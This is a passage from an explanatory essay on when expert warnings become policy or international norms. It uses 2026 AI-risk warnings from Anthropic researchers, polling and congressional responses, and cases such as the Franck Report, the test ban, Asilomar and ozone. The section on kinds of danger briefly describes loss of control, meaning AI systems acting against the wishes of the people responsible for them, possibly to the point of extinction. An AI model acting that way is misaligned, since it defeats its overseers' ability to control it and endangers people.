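# Expert warnings, the press and the AI regulation agenda: when warnings become policy and international norms, and when they do not

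## What agendas, priorities and norms are

Scientists have publicly warned governments about dangerous technologies since the first atomic bombs, and some have warned about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. Some warnings have led to treaties, but many have faded after a few weeks of news coverage. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. US senators of both parties responded within days. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported that the Democrat Mark Kelly said Washington needed to "wake up" and that the Republican Ted Cruz pointed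 to legislation against "catastrophic risks". By early December Congress had passed no such law. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described bills and drafts in circulation on 4 December, with no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final text.

Three months is a short time for a legislature, and the warning may still lead to a law in 2027. But the gap between hearing a warning and acting on it is much older than AI, and political scientists have terms to describe it.

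### Three agendas

An agenda is the short list of issues a group is paying serious attention to at a given time. The press's agenda is the subjects editors give space to, the public's is the problems on people's minds, and a government's is the matters its officials and legislators are working on. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues get onto one of these lists and others do not. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds or in the news, as distinct from what they think about it. Two people may find AI equally salient even if one believes it is harmless and the other believes it is lethal.

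The press, the public and government each have their own agenda, and the three can differ. In *A Failure to Communicate* (2013), the political scientists Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner write that policy scholars a generation earlier often simply assumed that press attention and public attention matched. They add that, long afterwards, communication scholars still studied how the press makes issues salient to the public, policy scholars studied what governments attend to, and hardly anyone examined all three agendas in one study. So even good evidence that coverage gets people thinking about an issue does not show whether a government then does anything. The article also summarises Wolfe's own work on Congress, which found that coverage affected how fast a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it did.

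The lists differ partly because each group is short of something different. Editors need events, so a resignation is news on the day, but the same danger is not news six months later if nothing has changed. Most people can worry about only so much, and much of their worry goes to their own bills. Legislators are short of time and staff. When Solender (2026) described the reaction to Coxon in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action, but the House had only four more days in session before the November election. One senior committee Democrat told him anonymously that "it would be a waste" for staff to learn a great deal about AI if a special committee could do the work instead. After Democrats won both chambers, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the special committee to protect their own territory, a motive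 unrelated to whether the danger is real, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Concern and priority

A policy priority is an issue on which a government uses scarce resources, such as floor time, budget, staff or diplomatic capital, rather than only speaking about it. Voters face a similar constraint because each has many opinions but cannot express them separately in a single vote for a candidate.

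Two American polls, taken a month apart by the same organisation, show the difference between considering an issue important and ranking it among the highest priorities. In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In October the centre asked registered voters what the next Congress should treat as its highest priorities. About 8 in 10 chose lowering the cost of living, about 7 in 10 ending the war with Iran, and about 4 in 10 new laws on AI (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026).

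A voter can therefore think AI is moving too fast and still vote on grocery prices, as many apparently did. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people taken around the November election, about 6 in 10 said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it. Only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, while about half said the same of high prices, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). A legislator who neglects AI risks losing the voters who called it crucial, but can probably keep most of the others who worry about AI and vote on something else.

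Other polls from the same election look less discouraging for people who want AI laws. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, and they read the result as a mandate to address AI policy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. These shares are higher than the quarter of voters who called AI crucial, partly because "crucial" is a higher bar than "major" and probably also because these polls asked about data centers. Earlier CBS polling had traced opposition to data centers to their effects on the environment and local resources, so people who vote against them may not be worried about human extinction. The quarter who called AI crucial looks like the better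 gauge of priority, and it is still a large bloc of voters.

### From coverage to compliance

People who argue about whether a warning "worked" often mean different things by the word, such as a month of headlines or a treaty. It helps to separate seven stages, each with its own evidence.

| Stage | What has happened | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | News outlets report the warning | Number of articles or broadcast items about it over a period |
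| Public concern | Many people say that the danger worries them | Polls that ask about the danger by name |
| Public priority | People put it ahead of other problems | "Most important problem" polls, rankings, exit polls |
| Government attention | Officials and legislators take it up | Hearings, mentions in speeches and debates, bills introduced |
| Formal decision | A body with authority commits itself to a step | Bills that a committee reports (sends on to the full chamber), executive orders, mandates to negotiate a treaty |
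| Binding rule | A law or treaty obliges someone to do or stop doing something | Laws and treaties in force |
| Compliance | Those under the obligation meet it | Inspections, required reports, violations and penalties |

Warnings do not always go through these stages in order. Officials sometimes act on a danger that few voters have heard of, and a government can adopt a rule that it never enforces. Each measure can also mislead in a different way.

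Article counts are the crudest measure of an agenda. A search for "artificial intelligence" returns share prices and product launches along with warnings, so a rising count may reflect an industry boom rather than alarm. Poll results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Asking whether AI is dangerous already puts AI in the respondent's mind. For about 90 years, the polling firm Gallup has asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country, which is a much harder test for an issue to pass. Gallup took the question worldwide in 2025. Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek news report on the results, put the average share naming the economy at 23% across 107 countries, more than double the share for work, politics or safety. Americans were unusual in that about a third named politics and government, according to Associated Press' *Americans are exceptionally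 anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

Survey questions that allow only one answer leave little room for new issues. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll chose the economy as the single most important issue and 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Familiar issues also led when voters could rate many issues separately. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in the Gallup survey that Saad (2026) described in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

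Government attention is easy to show and easy to overcount, because a single legislator can introduce a bill. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The association wants one national rulebook in place of state laws and has some reason to make the number of bills look high, but its figures still show that a tally of bills would have overstated the number of new laws more than eightfold. In the US Senate, the warning of September 2026 had produced only attention by the end of that month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar both said their talks were at a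 standstill and that no committee would act before the election.

A formal decision may also bind nobody outside the government that takes it. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI regulation with President Donald Trump. A negotiating mandate instructs diplomats to draft a treaty, but it imposes no duty on any state until the treaty exists and the state joins it. A treaty or protocol that legally obliges the states that join is called a binding instrument. Decisions can also go against the people who give warnings. For a year the federal government tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) put it.

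Legislatures can replace a law after passing it, so a count of states with AI laws can miss changes in what those laws require. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024. In May 2026 its governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

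### Norms

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind, in this case mostly states, ought to behave. Most states have no space programme, but this is a habit rather than a norm because nobody would reproach a state for starting one. The 8 in 10 Americans who want their government to keep AI under human control do not make a norm among states, because states themselves must share the expectation. Those Americans would have helped to make one if governments came to expect such control of each other and objected when one of them gave it up.

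A law has a text, an effective date, and a body that can amend it or punish a breach. A norm may have none of these and is enforced mainly by disapproval. Norms are therefore harder to observe, and the clearest evidence of one often comes when somebody breaks it. Offenders who recognise a norm tend to deny the act, hide it or plead an exception. After sarin, a nerve gas, killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the Syrian government denied responsibility, which it would have had little reason to do if it had expected no condemnation.

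Norms can exist without a treaty. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear-armed states have joined no treaty that bans the use of such weapons outright. Fear of retaliation explains some of that restraint, but it explains less in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where nuclear-armed states lost wars to opponents without nuclear weapons.

A treaty can exist without a norm, or long before one develops. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, dozens of states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan, Italy and Germany all signed it, but Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy and Germany had each invaded another country by the end of 1939. Some legal scholars trace the later norm against conquest back to the pact, so it may have been premature rather than empty.

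The number of states that accept a norm matters less than which ones do. A norm cannot achieve its purpose unless certain states, called critical states, accept it. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the United States and China are the obvious critical states, because their companies build most of those models. Governments can also promote a norm opposed to the one the warners want. In the month Coxon resigned, the United States pressed the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, as The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* noted.

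### Who gives the warnings, and about what

"Intellectual" is a slightly old-fashioned but useful word for the people who give these warnings. It covers scientists, philosophers, authors, and company researchers when they address the public on the basis of their knowledge or arguments rather than an office they hold. For example, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that companies' pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, was like Russian roulette. Coxon and Hubinger also qualify because they posted their views publicly, whereas the same sentences in an internal memo would have been advice to an employer.

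Company heads are harder to classify. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, which is as grim as many academic warnings. But he leads a firm that any AI law would regulate, so he is better classed with the interested parties, even when he agrees with the critics. Researchers have interests too. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, which is good evidence that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right. The senior Democrat who spoke anonymously to Solender thought Coxon was wrong, and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

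The warnings concern three kinds of danger. Present harms are those that AI already does in ordinary use, such as lost jobs, unfair automated decisions, or data centers' strain on power and water supplies. Misuse means people using AI to hurt others, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Loss of human control means AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them, in the worst case causing human extinction. The public distinguishes between these dangers. In a survey of 2,051 American adults in mid-September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Fear of losing jobs was also widespread. One person can hold several of these worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Los Angeles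 Times quoted, mainly feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also mentioned the killer robots of the film *Terminator*.

Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect, cause or remedy stands out. Speakers frame an issue when they choose which danger to stress, because different dangers suggest different remedies. Job losses suggest labour policy, and misuse suggests security testing before a model's release. Loss of control suggests a "kill switch" that lets people shut a system down, as one bipartisan House bill proposed, or the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Three days after Coxon's post, Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson would bring an AI bill to the floor the following week. The bill dealt narrowly with data centers, and Johnson had given no sign of planning anything on the danger Coxon had described.

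## 1945 to 1992: scientists' warnings about atomic weapons, gene splicing, ozone and climate

Between 1945 and 1992, scientists warned governments about four dangers that research had created or uncovered: nuclear weapons, gene splicing, the loss of the ozone layer and climate warming. One warning may never have reached the minister it was addressed to, while another led to a treaty that every state has joined. The outcomes differed partly because some evidence was stronger, but probably more because of what governments had to give up to act.

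### A secret warning, 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, working on the secret American project to build an atomic bomb, wrote a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Germany, whose scientists they had feared would build a bomb first, had surrendered a month earlier. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead because the basic physics was common knowledge. It estimated that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The first part of that forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

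The scientists proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in the desert or on a barren island, then negotiating international control. Inspectors could ration uranium ore or track every pound mined. But if no agreement was likely, they wrote, even a demonstration would be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, had attached a cover note complaining that the authors ignored the lives the bomb might save. The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, had already decided on 1 June to recommend dropping it on Japan without warning.

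Other scientists advising the government disagreed with Franck. On 16 June the committee's scientific panel (Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi) recommended military use. The panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", but added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. A later petition by Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, gathered well over a hundred signatures at two laboratories but did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

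Secrecy kept the warning out of the press, so the scientists could only try to persuade people who had already made up their minds. The public first read the report in May 1946, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which members of Franck's circle had helped to found. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that army censors had removed several purely political passages. One of them, as far as he could read it under the ink, expressed a fear that other nations would come to see the United States as a new Germany. By the time the report was published, the US government was working on its own plan for international control, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946 and which the Soviet Union rejected.

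### Fallout and the test ban

The next famous warning was public from the start. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement in London signed by nine other scientists and by Albert Einstein, who had signed it days before his death. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and said that among experts "the men who know most are the most gloomy". It argued that a ban on the bomb alone would fail because both sides would start building bombs again as soon as a war began. It therefore asked governments to give up war itself, but none did.

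The manifesto had a more modest result. It led to a 1957 meeting of scientists in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and then to regular conferences where scientists from both sides of the Cold War, some of them close to their governments, could discuss disarmament informally. Linus Pauling, an American chemist who was not a neutral judge because he had signed the manifesto, later credited the conferences with helping to bring about the 1963 test ban treaty.

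Radioactive fallout gave campaigners a danger that people could imagine in their own food. In the spring of 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll released 15 megatons, almost twice what the testers had expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics, while its internal studies were leading to questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that enters the food supply. This account comes from *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents.

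In May 1957 Pauling drafted an appeal to stop nuclear tests, and within two weeks more than 2,000 American scientists had signed it. President Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence". Pauling took a wider petition to the United Nations in January 1958. The National Library of Medicine counts 9,235 signatures on it, while Pauling later gave a figure of 11,021, from 49 countries.

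In his Nobel lecture, *Science and Peace*, Pauling (1963) estimated that fission products from the nuclear tests would cause about 100,000 children to be born with gross defects. Carbon-14, which decays over thousands of years, would cause 1.5 million more. He said the true figures might be one-fifth as large or five times as large, and that the errors could be larger still. The US government's estimate of American deaths from leukaemia and bone cancer ranged from 0 to 100,000. A federal study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Pauling was therefore right that the tests did harm, and officials who denied it were wrong, but nobody in 1957 could have said how much harm they did.

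Burr and Montford's documents show why a treaty took six more years. Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly because he thought the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But his atomic energy chief and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep the American lead. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was halting its tests, which put pressure on Washington. That summer experts from both sides agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests, and in the autumn the three nuclear powers stopped testing and began to negotiate.

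The test-ban talks stalled over inspections. Underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, and the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 Washington would have accepted eight to ten visits a year, perhaps as few as five, while Moscow offered two or three. Part of the American worry arose because Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, an error that went uncorrected for years because their work was so secret. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States had followed. Pauling estimated that tests in 1961 and 1962 accounted for three quarters of all the explosive power tested up to 1963.

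Negotiators broke the deadlock by banning only the tests that did not require inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. More than a hundred countries signed, but France and China did not, and both kept testing in the atmosphere. Fear of fallout was only one motive for the treaty. President Kennedy wanted above all to stop more countries, particularly China, from getting the bomb, and his negotiator believed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China.

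The petition and the protests helped to put testing on the agenda and made a refusal to negotiate embarrassing. They led to a binding treaty, and the three governments that signed it in Moscow complied with it. But the treaty addressed fallout, which the public knew about from reports of contaminated milk, and not the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that it even made the arms race easier to continue, because underground tests became routine.

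### The nuclear freeze

By the end of the 1970s, tension between the superpowers was rising again. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, proposed that peace groups unite behind a single demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple enough to print on a ballot paper, and it asked neither side to disarm first.

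Wittner's sympathetic history, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, follows the campaign from there. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. Almost a million people demonstrated in New York that June. In the autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. The referendums covered about a third of the electorate and were then the largest vote on a single issue in American history. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% favoured a freeze and 20% opposed it.

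Few warnings have had that much measured public support, but the formal result was slight. On 4 May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described it as "non-binding and largely symbolic". Just before the vote, supporters of President Ronald Reagan had won an amendment, by 221 to 203, that would end a freeze if agreed cuts in weapons did not follow in time. Reagan said he could not "responsibly support" the result, and the Republican Senate defeated a similar resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election. Press coverage fell quickly after 1983, and by the late 1980s the movement had disappeared from public view.

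Wittner thinks the freeze campaign succeeded anyway. Reagan's aides set up an interdepartmental group to campaign against it. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The following year he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, met Western peace campaigners and adopted some of their ideas. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals.

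The timing and the later admissions of Reagan's own officials are good evidence that the freeze movement changed his language. The evidence that it led to cuts in weapons is weaker. The cuts came only under Gorbachev, who had economic reasons of his own, and they went furthest as the Soviet Union was falling apart. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, notes that former activists wrote most of the history of the freeze, while historians of Reagan tend to play down the threat it posed to him. The freeze movement, which campaigners took as a model for AI in December 2026, won almost every vote it held but never got its treaty.

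### A taboo without a ban

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the most senior American military officer, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Other officials expected the bomb to become just another weapon. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has tried to explain why they were wrong.

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, describes several other cases in which, like Vietnam and Afghanistan, fear of retaliation explains little of the restraint. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb or an overwhelming advantage for about ten years after 1945, yet it did not use the weapon in Korea. It also did not use it against Iraq in 1991, and Britain did not use it against Argentina in 1982. None of those opponents could have answered with a nuclear strike. Several of them had attacked a nuclear power's forces, which suggests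 that they did not expect a nuclear reply.

Her explanation is a norm that became strong enough to call a taboo, which she defines as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, based on the belief that such use is wrong. She looks for evidence in leaders' private statements, United Nations votes, treaties that restrict where states may put the weapons, and military plans that came to rely on them less. She argues that norms make some courses of action less likely, but she doesn't claim that the taboo explains everything.

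Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that the antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb built the norm against using nuclear weapons despite steady American resistance. The United States relied on the bomb for its security and did not want the world to regard it as illegitimate. Non-nuclear states repeatedly passed UN resolutions calling nuclear use illegal, and the nuclear powers kept voting against them. The resolutions were not binding, but they made using the weapon politically harder, and a tentative taboo already existed by the time the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s. If she is right, the manifestos and petitions that failed to get a ban did help to change what governments thought they could do.

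Leaders may have avoided nuclear weapons out of prudence rather than moral restraint, since a strike would have alarmed allies, set a precedent for enemies and often achieved little on the battlefield. Tannenwald's replies to this objection are strongest where archives show officials treating the weapon as unusable before they had weighed the consequences, and weakest where both motives would have led to the same decision. Public support for the taboo also looks weak. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that a majority of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to avoid an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers.

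Russia's war in Ukraine has tested the norm against using nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) examined a count of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and the end of 2024 and dismissed most of them as rhetoric. It made an exception for late September and early October 2022, when evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian advances. They did not use them, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that was due to the taboo and how much to American warnings. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes the taboo as fast diminishing. Threats weaken a norm, but a leader's decision to hold back after making them is some evidence that it still works.

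### Gene splicing: scientists stop themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique the press called gene splicing. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

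In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern was based on possible dangers, since there were almost no data on actual ones. University researchers appear to have complied.

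In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into official guidelines. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, but they did not apply to private companies.

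The warning went from a letter to enforceable rules in less than two years, largely because Berg and his colleagues were asking people like themselves to stop doing something they controlled, whereas Franck had to persuade a secretary of war. Few laboratories could do the work, the same agency funded many of them, and a pause delayed them by only months. No company yet had a product to protect. The scientists also acted out of self-interest. Lawyers at Asilomar told them that they might be liable for accidents, and many feared that politicians would write stricter rules if they did not write their own. The restraint failed where these conditions did not hold. In the same decade, the Soviet Union began a secret programme that used the new genetics to develop biological weapons, in breach of a treaty it had just joined.

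Critics objected to who had taken part. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although the risk fell on everybody. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the programme, which made agreement easier but excluded questions that a wider public might have asked first. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments at Harvard and had a panel of residents review them. The panel allowed the work to continue with a few extra safeguards. Congress considered several bills but passed none, and the NIH relaxed its rules as years went by without an accident.

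### Ozone

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974. It concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators because they do not react with anything. For that reason, the two men argued, CFCs last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in a cycle:

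Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and reacts again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland had only laboratory chemistry and a calculation, with no measurement of actual ozone loss.

They took the finding to the press, and American consumers began to give up aerosols before the government acted. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, a cheap step because other propellants already existed. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and industrial cleaning, and after 1980 the issue slipped down the agenda. Du Pont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were harmful. Once new regulation looked unlikely, it cut back its search for substitutes.

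In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that required research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted the loss. Newspapers printed satellite maps of the "hole", which let readers see the effect of an invisible chemical process. In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for halving production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

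Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The results of the aircraft expedition that showed it came out two weeks later. Industry's change of position mattered at least as much as the hole. In 1986 Du Pont announced that it would support international limits. American producers expected tighter rules at home, perhaps through the courts, and preferred a treaty that would also bind their European competitors. Du Pont also knew that it could develop substitutes if a rule created a market for them, so the substitutes were partly a result of regulation rather than a lucky precondition for it. In March 1988, after a scientific panel had tied ozone losses to CFCs, the company said it would stop making them.

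A group of atmospheric scientists who shared a diagnosis and worked inside or close to several governments supplied the talks with evidence. Political scientists later studied such groups as "epistemic communities". Governments then tightened the protocol, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries. Every UN member state has since joined the protocol. Compliance has been good but not automatic. In 2018 data from monitoring stations showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. In 2022 a UN scientific panel expected the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066.

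### Climate

Scientists warned governments about carbon dioxide well before the public took much notice. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The report had little effect. On 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heat wave, James Hansen, director of a NASA research institute, told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. *The New York Times* put his testimony on its front page.

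Many of his colleagues thought he had gone too far, given the available data, but by the end of that year the UN had a permanent scientific panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In June 1992 more than 150 states signed a framework convention in Rio de Janeiro, committing to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Diplomats had copied the approach that worked for ozone, with a general convention first and a protocol with numerical targets later. At the insistence of the United States, the convention gave rich countries only a non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

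As a group, those countries met the aim, largely because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed, but American emissions rose by more than a tenth. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but none for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. The Global Carbon Project, a research consortium, puts worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at about 22 billion tonnes in 1992 and more than 37 billion in 2024.

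The climate warning achieved more than the freeze did. It led to a treaty in force, annual conferences and a scientific panel that governments accept as an authority, and emissions would probably have grown faster without them. But the economics were less favorable than for ozone. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the replacement. Fossil fuels supplied more than four fifths of the world's energy in 1992, the alternatives cost far more, and coal and oil companies had nothing to gain from switching. Some of them paid for campaigns that stressed scientific doubt. The convention committed governments to a goal but postponed decisions on nearly all the costs of meeting it.

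### Why warnings fail, and the false alarms nobody studies

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, tried to explain such failures more generally in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 with a second volume in 2013. The two volumes compare dozens of hazards, including asbestos, leaded petrol and overfishing. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. *Late lessons* found that, in case after case, officials had treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, nobody had paid for long-term monitoring, and regulators were too close to the industry they regulated. It recommends acting on weaker proof when the possible damage is large and hard to reverse.

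In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto doubt the usual explanation that leaders fail to act on warnings of armed conflict because they lack political will. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade a particular person. Whether it works depends a good deal on whether that person already trusts the source, what else is happening, and whether the warning includes something they could do. This fits 1945 fairly well, because Stimson's circle had its own trusted scientists, Franck was not one of them, and his proposal would have meant reversing a decision in the middle of a war. It also fits ozone, where by 1987 officials who accepted the warning had a practical measure to adopt.

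Both studies have to deal with hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 using accounts of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People told how the war ended judged that outcome more likely than people who were not told, and were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. A historian who knows that asbestos kills will find Deane's report striking, but her superiors read it among many other complaints, some of which led nowhere.

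Studies that begin with disasters and look back for warnings cannot show how often similar warnings were wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they did not. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived, and some of them developed a paralysing illness after the injection. Few scholars build theories on such episodes. An exception is a chapter in the European agency's second volume, where Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four, including the swine flu, really were false alarms. Most of the rest were real risks or remained unsettled. This is evidence against the claim that regulators constantly panic over nothing. But the list contained only cases that critics of regulation had complained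 about, so it cannot show what share of all warnings prove false, and it would rarely include false warnings that everyone ignored.

A warning that people heed can also come to look like a false alarm. No epidemic ever came out of a gene-splicing laboratory, which may mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small. Later experiments suggested that the danger was small, and the NIH relaxed its rules as a result. Other warnings cannot be tested this way. In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 may have helped limit the number, or Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

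## 1968 to 2017: what research found about the power of the press over politics

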